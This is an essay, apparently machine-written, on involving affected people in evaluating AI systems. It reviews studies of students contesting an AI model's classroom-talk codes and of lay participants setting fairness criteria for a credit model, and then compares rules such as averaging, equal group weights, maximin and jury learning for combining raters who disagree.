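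The students usually agreed with the model's labels. When they disagreed, sometimes the model had made a mistake, and sometimes the students were disputing the codes themselves. In one case, a student, Diego, had counted aloud, "Sixty. Seventy.", and the model labelled this as a claim. He said that a claim gives an answer, whereas he was only counting. The researchers thought their coding scheme already made that distinction, so the model had applied it wrongly.

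While working on a problem, a girl called Ximena said that maths annoyed her, and the model labelled the remark "off-task". She objected that she was "talking about math but not in a good way". The codebook defined off-task talk as talk unrelated to the assigned task, and a teacher might well have applied the same label. Ximena was arguing for a broader idea of what working on maths includes.

Diego's remark that he felt the answer was 28 "for some reason" falls between the two. The model labeled it a claim, and the codebook did count a conjecture as a claim. Diego said he was guessing and asked why there was no code for a guess.

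Correcting the label for Diego's counting would make the coding more accurate, while accepting Ximena's argument would change what the coding measures, so that frustrated students would appear to spend more of the lesson on task. The researchers did not recode the lessons with the students' changes or test whether a teacher would act differently on the new results. Their study therefore shows that students noticed different things, but not that their involvement changed the scores or improved teaching.

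A student also has an interest in not being recorded as off-task, so the team shouldn't accept objections automatically. But Ximena's explanation is evidence about what she was doing. The first author had visited the class seven times over the year, which may have made the students more candid, or more eager to help. Four students and two transcripts are too few to show how often such disagreements would arise elsewhere, and the students had no part in designing the codes.

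The study also offers some evidence for ordinary professional checking. Before the students saw any labels, the researchers had clarified the definitions and fixed inconsistencies in the educators' coding. The model's F1 score for "question" rose from 0.72 to 0.95, which they attribute to the more consistent human codes. For "disagree", it rose only from 0.43 to 0.47. A team could make some of these corrections without consulting students, but it wouldn't have learned from those corrections that the scheme had no code for a guess.

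### Forty-seven ideas of fairness

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people with no AI training to judge a model that rates people's credit as good or bad. The researchers had trained the model on a public German dataset of 1,000 people, and it was right 76% of the time. They recruited participants through public notices and a university's social media. The participants' average age was 31, and 12 had previously had a loan approved. None had applied for credit through this model, so they were "affected" only in the sense that anyone who borrows money may face one like it.

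Each participant first explained what fairness meant to them. A researcher then introduced eight standard measures of fairness and helped them turn their own ideas into criteria that a computer could check. They produced 47 criteria:

| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing measure | 15 | Creditworthy people in unskilled jobs get a good rating as often as others |
| A combination of existing measures | 8 | Men and women get good ratings equally often, and changing someone's gender never changes their rating |
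| A new measure of results | 6 | A limit on how often the model rejects creditworthy people |
| A rule about how the model decides | 18 | Gender has no weight, and credit history has the most |

Fairness experts usually begin with legally protected features such as age and gender. Only two of the 15 criteria that used an existing measure did so. The criterion about unskilled workers, for example, requires that

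$$P(\text{rated good} \mid \text{creditworthy, unskilled}) = P(\text{rated good} \mid \text{creditworthy, other job})$$

The participant's criterion could change the verdict on a model. Suppose a hypothetical model gives a good rating to 88% of creditworthy men and 88% of creditworthy women, but to only 75% of creditworthy people in unskilled jobs, compared with 90% of those in other jobs. An assessor who checks only gender would approve the model, but applying the participant's criterion would reveal a gap of 15 percentage points between job types. Most of the limits that participants set on such gaps were between 0% and 20%. The model would fail under a 10% limit but pass under a 20% limit.

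Participants saw how the real model performed on their criteria, but Luo and colleagues don't report how those results compared with a standard assessment, so the study shows what people would measure but not how much the verdict would change. No group of experts did the same exercise, so the study can only compare participants' criteria with usual practice as earlier research describes it. Participants also learned the standard measures before they wrote their own, which may have influenced them, although the researchers' pilot suggested otherwise.

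Some of the criteria might not achieve what the participants wanted. Ten criteria banned certain features, such as gender, from the model's training. But a model trained without gender data can still treat men and women differently if their jobs or savings differ. To find out whether the criteria would make lending fairer, researchers would have to build models that meet them and examine who gets loans.

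The study is more encouraging about whether people can do this kind of work. Participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a test of fairness concepts. They found the task mentally demanding, at about 12 on a 21-point scale, but rated the overall workload at 7. However, they had a researcher beside them, and the model was unusually simple. Unlike a language model, it had one weight for each feature, so anyone could check whether gender had a weight of zero.

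### Which study supports which conclusion

| Study | People noticed different things | Their input changed the scores | More accurate, or better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Yes, but hardly for the saree | Not measured | Tested only against the judgments behind the rubrics |
| Community Scorers | Yes, since the leads' rankings differed from those of most metrics | Yes | Closer to the leads' ratings, with no clear gain over the best ready-made metric |
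| Santos-Deonizio and colleagues | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes, compared with usual practice | Not reported | Not measured |

The first column is the easiest to fill because researchers can usually find some difference when they ask new people what matters. But a difference of opinion doesn't show who is right. A closer match with the community's wishes may be enough on questions of preference, such as which keyboard a picture should show, but it isn't enough on questions of fact.

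### Hours and money

Participation was fairly cheap where researchers asked for one session. Luo and colleagues gave each of their 18 participants a voucher worth US$20 for about 95 minutes, a total of $360 for 28.5 hours, or less than $13 an hour. Johnson and colleagues paid participants £75 in the UK and 500 rupees (then less than £5) in India for similar work. Researchers commonly adjust pay to local prices, but an Indian participant who learned of the difference might reasonably ask why her knowledge was valued so much less.

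The Community Scorers took much longer, with each organisation spending three to four months on the research. The Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments, which represents more than 3,000 learners, began with a workshop for 16 people and then consulted more than 50 on visits to schools in towns and villages. These consultations gave the lead the authority to rate images for the community. A team that skipped them could collect 300 ratings in a few days, but those ratings would be one person's opinion.

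The workload also affected the quality of the result. One organisation did not supply all 300 ratings, and its scorer was unreliable. If communities have to find the time themselves, those with the fewest staff will tend to get the worst tools.

None of these figures includes the researchers' time, which may well have cost more than the participants'. Luo's team had to write code during the sessions whenever a participant wanted something the software couldn't do. Santos-Deonizio and colleagues spent months getting to know one class, and say this limited how many students they could include.

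Professional checking is expensive too. The 789 interviews that sociologists coded for Ashwin and colleagues contained roughly 10,000 questions and answers. A commissioner should compare the cost of participation with the cost of properly checking an AI's work another way, not with the cost of leaving it unchecked.

### The missing comparison

None of these five studies compares a senior evaluator's review with distributed or participatory oversight, so they do not show whether a community panel would find more errors than a good lead evaluator or a team in which junior staff can reopen a code.

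A direct comparison could use the interviews from the job-training example. Before any review began, researchers would ask the interviewees what they had meant and keep their answers as the standard. They would then randomly assign evaluation teams to one of three arrangements: a lead who checks alone, a team that shares the checking, or a team that shares it with other dialect speakers. Every arrangement would get the same number of paid hours, since otherwise the panel might do better only because it had more time to check. The researchers would record how many wrong codes each team corrected, how many right codes it made wrong, and how much money it spent.

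They should also plant a few statistical errors, so that the test could show where participants have no advantage.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose a lead alone corrects 60% of wrong codes, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of wrong codes they need for each arrangement is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.8 - 0.6)^2} \approx 78$$

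This assumes that each correction is independent, but a team that misses one polite refusal will probably miss others. If each team reviews ten wrong codes and the similarity within a team is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the number needed rises to about 149, which requires 15 teams for each arrangement, or 45 in all. Few evaluation offices could provide that many teams, though several commissioners could pool theirs.

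To learn whether participation leads to better decisions, the researchers could give the finished reports to funders and ask each whether they would renew, change or close the course. If the funders' choices differed, someone would still have to follow the next group of trainees to find out which choice served them better.

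## How to combine judgments that disagree

The more people take part in an evaluation, the more often they will disagree, but the report usually has to give one result. The rule for combining their judgments determines whose judgments affect that result. Under some rules, a dialect speaker on the panel can vote on every code without ever changing a score.

### Facts, interpretations and values

Suppose that in an evaluation of an AI system, ten people rate a chatbot's reply to a parent who asked how to claim a childcare allowance. Eight raters from a majority group score it 5 out of 5, and two from a minority group score it 1. The two could have very different reasons:

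| Kind of disagreement | What the two raters might say | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The reply sends parents to an office that has closed | Check the address and correct it |
| Interpretation | "Families who can't cope" sounds like an accusation of neglect | Ask readers from both groups how they understand it, then reword it |
| Value | The reply tells parents to ask relatives for money first, which a public service shouldn't do | Hear the reasons, then apply a rule |

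People may disagree about a reply because of facts, wording or values. The same score can reflect any of these, so the team needs to ask for reasons before it combines the judgments. If the reply sends people to an office that has closed, it is wrong however many people liked it, and the team shouldn't average the scores. Condorcet's case for majority voting also assumes that one answer is correct. When people understand a phrase differently, both groups may be right about how it sounds to them, and new wording may satisfy everyone. Disagreements about values can remain after any amount of checking and rewording, so they are where the team most needs a rule for combining judgments.

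Dissent is useful on factual questions too. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) point out that experts disagree in informative ways even when they label clinical data. People who disagree expect reasons from each other, so the group ends up with more evidence. A majority vote can remove a minority's view from the result, while an average weakens it.

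### Five rules for ten scores

Suppose the dispute about the childcare reply is about values. The three simplest ways of combining the scores with an average give

$$\frac{8 \times 5 + 2 \times 1}{10} = 4.2 \qquad \frac{5 + 1}{2} = 3.0 \qquad \min(5, 1) = 1.0$$

These are the mean of all raters, the mean with equal weight for each group, and the lowest group mean. Two other rules are also common:

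| Rule | Score | What it assumes | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common score | 5.0 | There is one right answer, and most raters can find it | Questions of fact |
| Mean of all raters | 4.2 | Everyone's points mean the same and count the same | The raters mirror the people who will use the reply, and a low score means a minor annoyance |
| Equal weight for each group | 3.0 | Each group has a claim as a group, whatever its size | Two language communities share a service |
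| Double weight for the worse-off group | 2.3 | A gain matters more to people who are doing badly | One group already gets worse service |
| Lowest group mean | 1.0 | A gain for one group can't make up for harm to another | The harm is serious and people can't avoid the service |

The utilitarian rule chooses the option with the highest mean score, which maximises total welfare. As *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes, averaging people's preferences requires a common scale. If the majority raters give a 5 to any polite response and the minority raters give it only to perfect ones, part of the gap between their scores comes from how they use the scale.

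The mean also depends on whom the team hired. With five raters from each group, it would be 3.0, even though nobody had changed their mind. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) considers an extreme case in which two groups want opposite things and make up 99% and 1% of the population. An algorithm that maximises total welfare then follows the majority completely.

Equal weighting gives each minority rater four times the influence of a majority rater. That may be fair, but it gives power to whoever defines the groups. Splitting the majority into men and women, for example, would raise the score from 3.0 to 3.7.

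*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the last two rules in the table. The maximin rule picks the option that is best for the worst-off group. The prioritarian rule adds up the groups' results but gives the worst-off group extra weight. Maximin protects the two raters best, but the whole result then depends on their scores. If one of them changed her score from 1 to 5, the lowest group mean would rise from 1.0 to 3.0, while the overall mean would rise only from 4.2 to 4.6. A team that uses maximin needs more than two raters from its smallest group.

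The choice of rule can change what the team does. Suppose a second version of the reply scores 4 with the majority and 3 with the minority. Its mean is 3.8, which is lower than the first version's. But it has a higher equal-weight score, at 3.5, and a higher lowest group mean, at 3.0. It also has a higher product of the ten scores, at 589,824 to 390,625. Economists call this product Nash welfare, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that it ranks broad approval above a result that one group loves and another hates.

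The same paper warns that if each rater only chooses between two options, their choices can't show which option a more egalitarian rule would pick. If the ten raters only said which reply they preferred, the first would win by eight votes to two. Nobody would learn that the eight each gain one point from it while the other two each lose two points. A team that wants to protect a minority should therefore also ask raters how strongly they feel.

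### The discursive dilemma

A group can also contradict itself when every member is consistent. Suppose three evaluators of a public programme agree that it succeeded only if it reached the people in need and its benefits lasted:

| | Reached those in need? | Benefits lasted? | Succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator B | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator C | No | Yes | No |
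| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the team decides every line of its report by majority vote, the report will state that the programme met both conditions for success but did not succeed. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three workers vote on giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for doing so, yet all three workers vote against it.

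The dilemma is not necessarily rare. If each evaluator were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the two claims, a team of three would contradict itself in this way about 9% of the time. It can also arise with an LLM judge's rubric. Johnson and colleagues passed an image only if it met every criterion. Under that rule, a panel that voted on each criterion separately could pass an image that most of its members would reject.

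No clever voting system removes the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure for combining yes-or-no judgments on connected claims can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of views from each member
- treat all members alike
- treat all claims alike, so that the group's view of a claim depends only on the votes on that claim
- always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

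A team therefore has to give something up, usually the requirement to treat all the claims alike. The evaluators could vote only on reach and lasting benefits and derive the verdict from those votes, which makes the programme a success, or they could vote only on whether it succeeded, which makes it a failure. Voting on the two claims gives the funder reasons that support the verdict. I think this suits a report in which the team has to explain its verdict, although two of the three evaluators would be signing a verdict they reject.

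People also disagree about which claims should come first, and List and Pettit see no independent way to tell. A commissioner who wants good news could ask for separate votes on the two claims, and one who wants to close the programme could ask for a single vote on whether it succeeded. The team should choose the procedure before anyone knows how people will vote.

The team could instead leave some questions unanswered. List and Pettit cite a result that a group stays consistent if it accepts a claim only when a large enough majority supports it. For $k$ claims, the share in favour has to be more than $(k-1)/k$. Here $k$ is 3, counting success itself, so a claim needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which means all three votes in a team of three. The evaluators would then have no shared view on any of the three questions.

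### Six ways to settle a dispute

The same choice arises whenever reviewers disagree. In the childcare example, a team has at least six options:

| Option | What happens to the two low scores | Where it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior decides | She may accept or ignore them | Urgent decisions that people can appeal | Her own view becomes the standard |
| Majority vote | They lose | Questions of fact | The same people lose every time |
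| Deliberation | The raters explain them and the others respond | Misunderstandings | Pressure to agree |
| Separate scores for each community | The report prints both | Lasting differences in values or needs | Small groups give unstable scores |
| Veto | They block the reply | Serious harm that is hard to undo | One person can block everything |
| Published dissent | They appear beside the result, with reasons | Decisions that can't wait | Readers ignore them |

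List and Pettit suggest that a senior evaluator decide only when the group's votes conflict, and that members be able to appeal if enough of them think she has used this power badly. This suits a lead who is responsible for the report but can't quietly overrule an interviewer.

Deliberation can bring out information that a vote hides. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on how people label data for AI. It cites research on hate speech in conflict zones, where disagreement reached 71%, and argues that discussion among local experts brings out the missing context. Discussion may not produce agreement, however, and if the chair insists on it, the people with the least status will probably stay silent. House and Howe's deliberative evaluation doesn't depend on agreement, because the evaluator draws the conclusion.

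Requiring unanimity gives everyone a veto. List and Pettit warn that a group that needs wide agreement for every decision will usually be unable to act. A veto is easier to defend when it is limited to a defined harm, such as exposing someone's identity, and requires a written reason. The two raters could then block a reply that might identify a family, but not one they merely found tactless. A veto also favours the default outcome. Blocking a report leaves the old policy in place, which may be worse for the same community.

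A published dissent does not change the decision, so it gives the dissenters less power than a veto or a binding vote. It mainly helps readers. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement among informed people is evidence about how reliable a conclusion is, and that hiding it makes readers too confident. A dissent should state how many people disagreed, why, and what they would have concluded instead, and the team should publish its reply. In a small community, the reasons may reveal who wrote them, so the dissenters should approve the wording.

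A team can also combine these options, for example by discussing the reply, voting on it, reporting the scores by group and letting outvoted members publish their reasons.

### When high agreement is a warning

Evaluators often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) gives the usual reasons. High agreement suggests clear guidelines and reproducible results, while low agreement can point to vague instructions, poor training or a subjective task.

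But a team can also raise agreement by dropping the people who disagree. The ten raters form 45 pairs, and in 29 of them (64%) both raters gave the same score. If the team removes the two minority raters as unreliable, agreement rises to 100% and the mean rises from 4.2 to 5.0. A reader who sees only the new figures would think the evaluation had improved.

Munir and colleagues argue that standard agreement statistics encourage researchers to remove divergent raters, because doing so can raise the score. They also claim that high agreement requires such removal, which seems too strong, since people also agree about easy questions. They cite a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities before the analysis by dropping categories with few people. Exclusion can therefore happen during data cleaning, before anyone calculates agreement.

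Who the raters are can matter more than how clear the instructions are. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), people looked for arguments with an unstated part. Their agreement ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The task and guidelines were the same throughout, and the difference came mainly from who the raters were.

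*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that two groups can each agree internally and still disagree with each other. The dataset contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from AI models, each rated by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha, an independent researcher, looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels in 23.6% of these comparisons and preferred opposite answers in 9.2%. A team that had hired only one pair would have missed these disagreements, because its two raters would have agreed on all 2,885.

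The six models ranked in the same order with the experts' labels as with the crowdworkers', so the disagreement hardly mattered for ranking them, but Jha estimates that with ten models there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing place. The disagreement also affects how people check LLM judges. Three judges all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so a judge's agreement "with humans" depends partly on which humans the team hired. The study compared experts with crowdworkers rather than communities, and it can't show which group was right.

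Agreement among LLM judges is even weaker evidence. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found a kappa of about 0.6 between models, three times what comparison with human readers supported. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), models agreed with each other more than people did on nine of ten questions about online comments. On one of those nine, whether a comment was hate speech, the models' agreement with one another was among their highest (0.861), but their agreement with the typical human answer was the lowest of the ten (0.700). These two figures come from different statistics, so they are only roughly comparable.

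The tests that developers use to approve an LLM judge can also exclude a minority view. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated a larger and a smaller group of raters with different opinions. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated the pool. This was the intended result, because the test is designed to find the view that raters share. The paper recommends other versions of the test for teams that want each perspective represented.

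Careless raters also disagree, so low agreement is not good in itself. A team can check for carelessness by having some people rate the same items twice. Those who repeat their own scores but differ from others probably have a real difference of opinion. The team can also report how an LLM judge performs where people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the data. On a two-way version of the labels, the judge matched people 93% of the time where all five agreed, and about 76% of the time where the winning label had only two of the five votes.

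### Jury learning and later models of disagreement

Software can also keep each rater's opinion instead of merging them into one label. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method for this. It used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280 whose gender, race and politics were on record. The model learns to predict how each rater in the pool would rate a new comment.

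The user then describes who should sit on a jury of 12, for example six women and six men with a given mix of politics. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of those averages. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. In the childcare example, if a reply needs a mean of 4 to pass, replacing one majority rater with a minority rater who also scores it 1 would lower the mean from 4.2 to 3.8 and fail it. A reader could then see how much the result depends on who sat on the panel.

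On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The improvement was larger for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. Sixteen online moderators designed juries with 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors in the original data. Their juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, mostly more divisive ones. The changed verdicts aren't necessarily better, and some of the changes may come from the better model rather than the new jurors, because the researchers compared two different systems.

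Jury learning makes the choice of raters visible, but it doesn't give the raters power. A model predicts each juror's judgment, so the raters can't discuss a comment or object to the views attributed to them. Whoever chooses the jurors controls the result, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user could leave out a relevant group or choose racist jurors. They recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and remain accountable for the decisions. Participatory oversight would also require that affected people have a say in choosing the jurors.

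More recent methods rest on different assumptions about what disagreement means. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates how often each human rater confuses one verdict with another and how much the order of the answers sways each LLM judge. This works well when disagreement comes from mistakes. But estimating a rater's confusions assumes that each item has a right verdict, so such a model might treat the two minority raters as simply inaccurate.

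*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* avoids that by building a separate scorer for each community, trained on one lead's ratings. Disagreement within a community remains a problem. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on slurs that communities have reclaimed, hypothesises that members of the same community often disagree about which uses are hateful. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that some polarisation between raters doesn't match any possible grouping of them. Separate community scores can't explain that polarisation, so a team should keep the individual ratings as well as the group averages.

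### When a decision-maker needs one answer

A funder who has to either renew a course or close it might object that separate scores, such as 5 from one group and 1 from the other, don't help her decide.

She can have both the separate scores and a single answer if the team agrees on a decision rule in advance. For example, the team could rule out any option that scores below a set minimum with any group, then pick the one with the highest overall mean from the rest. With a minimum of 3, the first childcare reply fails despite its mean of 4.2, and the team uses the second. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that choosing by the mean alone can leave one group with almost nothing, even when another option within the same budget would have satisfied that group completely.

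A rule that requires every group's score to meet a minimum has to state what happens if no option does, such as a revision or a choice of the option whose lowest group score is highest. Many small groups also produce false alarms. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of falling below the minimum by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, assuming the groups' results are independent. The team should collect more ratings, or at least ask for reasons, before it fails a programme on the scores of three people.

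Using the minimum score is a value judgment, and so is using a plain average. An evaluator who sends the funder only a combined score of 4.2 has already made that judgment for her. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that weighting by population, weighting groups equally and protecting the worst off express different priorities. It suggests that when the stakes are high, affected people or public institutions may need to justify the rule used.

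The decision can differ between groups too. A chatbot can word its reply differently for different readers, and a training provider can hire a second teacher. If a course meets the minimum for everyone except dialect speakers, the report could advise the funder to renew it on condition that the provider offers a class in their dialect.
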